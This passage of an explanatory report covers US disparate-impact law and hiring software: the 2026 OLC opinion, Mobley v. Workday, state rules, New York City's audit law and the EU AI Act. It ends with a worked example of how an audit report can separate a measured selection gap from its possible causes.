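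Employment falls under Title VII, where disparate impact is part of the statute and private individuals can sue. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional. It did not call the statute itself unconstitutional. Instead, it proposed to read Title VII as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- Tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can lead to liability.
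- The people suing must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- They must also prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, they lose.

The presumption would cover diploma requirements like the one the Supreme Court rejected in Griggs. The third limit would be especially hard to meet in a case about software, because without held-out data, an alternative's accuracy on future applicants is nearly always debatable.

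*The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped checking its selection procedures because of the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

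The Guidelines were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion. By October 2026, the EEOC's proposal to rescind them was awaiting White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. OPM has removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, effective on 26 October 2026, rescinds the rules for federal contractors, including the part that contains the department's copy of the Guidelines.

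The federal government has renewed its approval of one set of record-keeping requirements and proposed ending another. On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the opinion, the White House office that reviews government paperwork extended its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. In July, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their workers each year by sex, race and type of job. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, quotes the agency's argument that the burden outweighs the benefit. The EEOC (2026) invited comments until 24 August. Nobody can calculate a selection rate from EEO-1 reports because they count employees and not applicants, but the reports can show where a group is scarce and where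 an investigation might start.

Employers still have reasons to keep selection data. Ogletree Deakins notes that statistics that once supported a disparate-impact claim can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC now prioritizes. The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts statistics as evidence for that purpose.

### Hiring software in court and in state law

The best-known case about hiring software is Mobley v. Workday, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. In July 2024, the judge allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make a vendor liable as well as its customers. In May 2025, she let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. That ruling decided who could join the case and did not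 establish that the software had disadvantaged anyone.

Age claims rely on a different statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded from its opinion. The opinion is therefore of little help to Workday on the age claim, even if a court finds its reasoning persuasive.

Some states have strengthened their own rules. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* reports that many are amending their laws to allow disparate-impact claims. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions and treat a company's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. An employer that hires nationwide may therefore need the same selection-rate records as before.

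### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before use. The employer must publish a summary of the audit that gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The summary must also include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people tested and the number whose race or sex is unknown.

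This law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the published figure might help someone sue under another one.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median for everyone tested. This gives employers a common method, but the median may be far from the cut-off they use. In the earlier example, men's scores averaged 50 and women's averaged 45, both with a standard deviation of 10. If equal numbers of men and women apply, about 60% of men and 40% of women score above the shared median, a ratio of 0.67. If an employer interviewed only people scoring above 60, the ratio would be 0.42, and the published audit would not show that ratio.

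An auditor may combine data from several of a vendor's customers. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. A company that supplied 200 of 100,000 applications could therefore publish a figure based almost entirely on other companies' applicants. Pooling can also hide adverse impact in individual positions. In the pymetrics data, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, but 82 positions had adverse impact.

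Few employers appear to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. A missing report may mean that the employer broke the law, used no such tool, or decided its tool was not covered. In December 2025, the state comptroller's office criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

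The European Union's AI Act has no four-fifths rule either. It classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk and requires providers to examine their data for bias, manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. It does not require companies to publish selection rates for each group. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring software, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

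### Whether disparate-impact law encourages quotas

The main objection to disparate-impact law is that it gives employers a reason to select by race or sex. An employer that treats everyone equally will still have a gap if the groups' qualification rates differ. It can then pay for a study to validate its test, risk a lawsuit, or adjust its selections until the gap disappears. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 19 to 34 essential items that the Guidelines require in a validation study's documentation, depending on the type of study. Some employers will adjust their selections if that is cheaper.

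The opinion's main example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven's fire department gave an exam for promotions, and white firefighters did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and the firefighters who had passed sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact lawsuit.

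New Haven shows that the pressure is real, but the opinion infers a general effect from incentives and court cases without measuring how often employers respond this way. The law also restricts the simplest ways of producing equal rates. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. An employer that can justify its test does not have to close the gap unless someone identifies a suitable alternative.

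The case for the doctrine is strongest where intent is hard to find or absent. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, thinks the law's central question, whether a tool measures what the job requires, still works for such tools. Perhaps nobody intended the career-break rule to exclude women, and the software may never have received any information about sex. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would probably miss the rule, however many capable women it rejected.

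The two sides also disagree about what an employer may do after finding a gap. The third step of a disparate-impact case assumes that employers can compare practices by their effects on different groups. But according to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a company could face legal risk if it replaced the first model in the table with the equally accurate second model because the second has a smaller gap. In Ricci, the Court distinguished between discarding results after people have taken a test and considering beforehand how to design a fair one. An employer is therefore in a stronger legal position if it compares models before using them and can give a job-related reason for its choice, such as a finding that career breaks do not predict performance.

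### Reporting one finding

In a lawsuit, the employer has a chance to answer the statistics. Readers of an audit report may see only the auditor's account, so the report itself has to separate the measured gap from its possible causes. For the interview example, with some invented details added, a report might read:

> Between 1 March and 30 April, 1,060 people applied for one job, customer adviser. Among applicants who stated their sex, the employer interviewed 180 of 600 men (30%) and 80 of 400 women (20%), a gap of 10 percentage points (95% interval: 4.6 to 15.4) and an impact ratio of 0.67 (0.51 to 0.82). The employer also interviewed 15 of the 60 applicants who did not state their sex. Depending on how many were women, the gap among all applicants is between 5.0 and 13.7 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap (p = 0.0004), and a mixture of different jobs cannot explain it, because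 everyone applied for the same one. The software passed 60% of men and 50% of women, and the recruiter then chose 50% of the remaining men and 40% of the remaining women. Changing only the first name on 500 résumés changed none of the software's decisions, so the software probably makes little or no use of first names. The auditor has not tested whether the recruiter responded to names or whether the software's career-break rule rejects capable women. The men who applied may also have been better qualified, and the data do not show whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of an interview. Next, the employer will give a skills test for the job to 300 men and 300 women chosen at random from all applicants, including those it rejected. If the women's pass rate is clearly more than two-thirds of the men's, differences in these skills cannot explain the whole gap.

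The two-thirds figure is the impact ratio. If treatment is equal, this ratio cannot be lower than the ratio of qualification rates. Stating this standard before the test prevents the auditor or the employer from choosing a convenient one afterwards. The test must also measure the skills equally well for men and women, and enough of the chosen applicants must take it.

The audit's findings would not justify writing, "The company's AI discriminates against women, who are a third less likely than equally qualified men to get an interview." Among all applicants who stated their sex, women were a third less likely than men to get an interview (20% against 30%), but nobody has compared equally qualified men and women. The gap also includes the effect of the recruiter's choices, and better-qualified male applicants remain a possible explanation, so the findings don't establish that the software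 discriminates. It would be just as wrong to call the software fair because changing the names made no difference.
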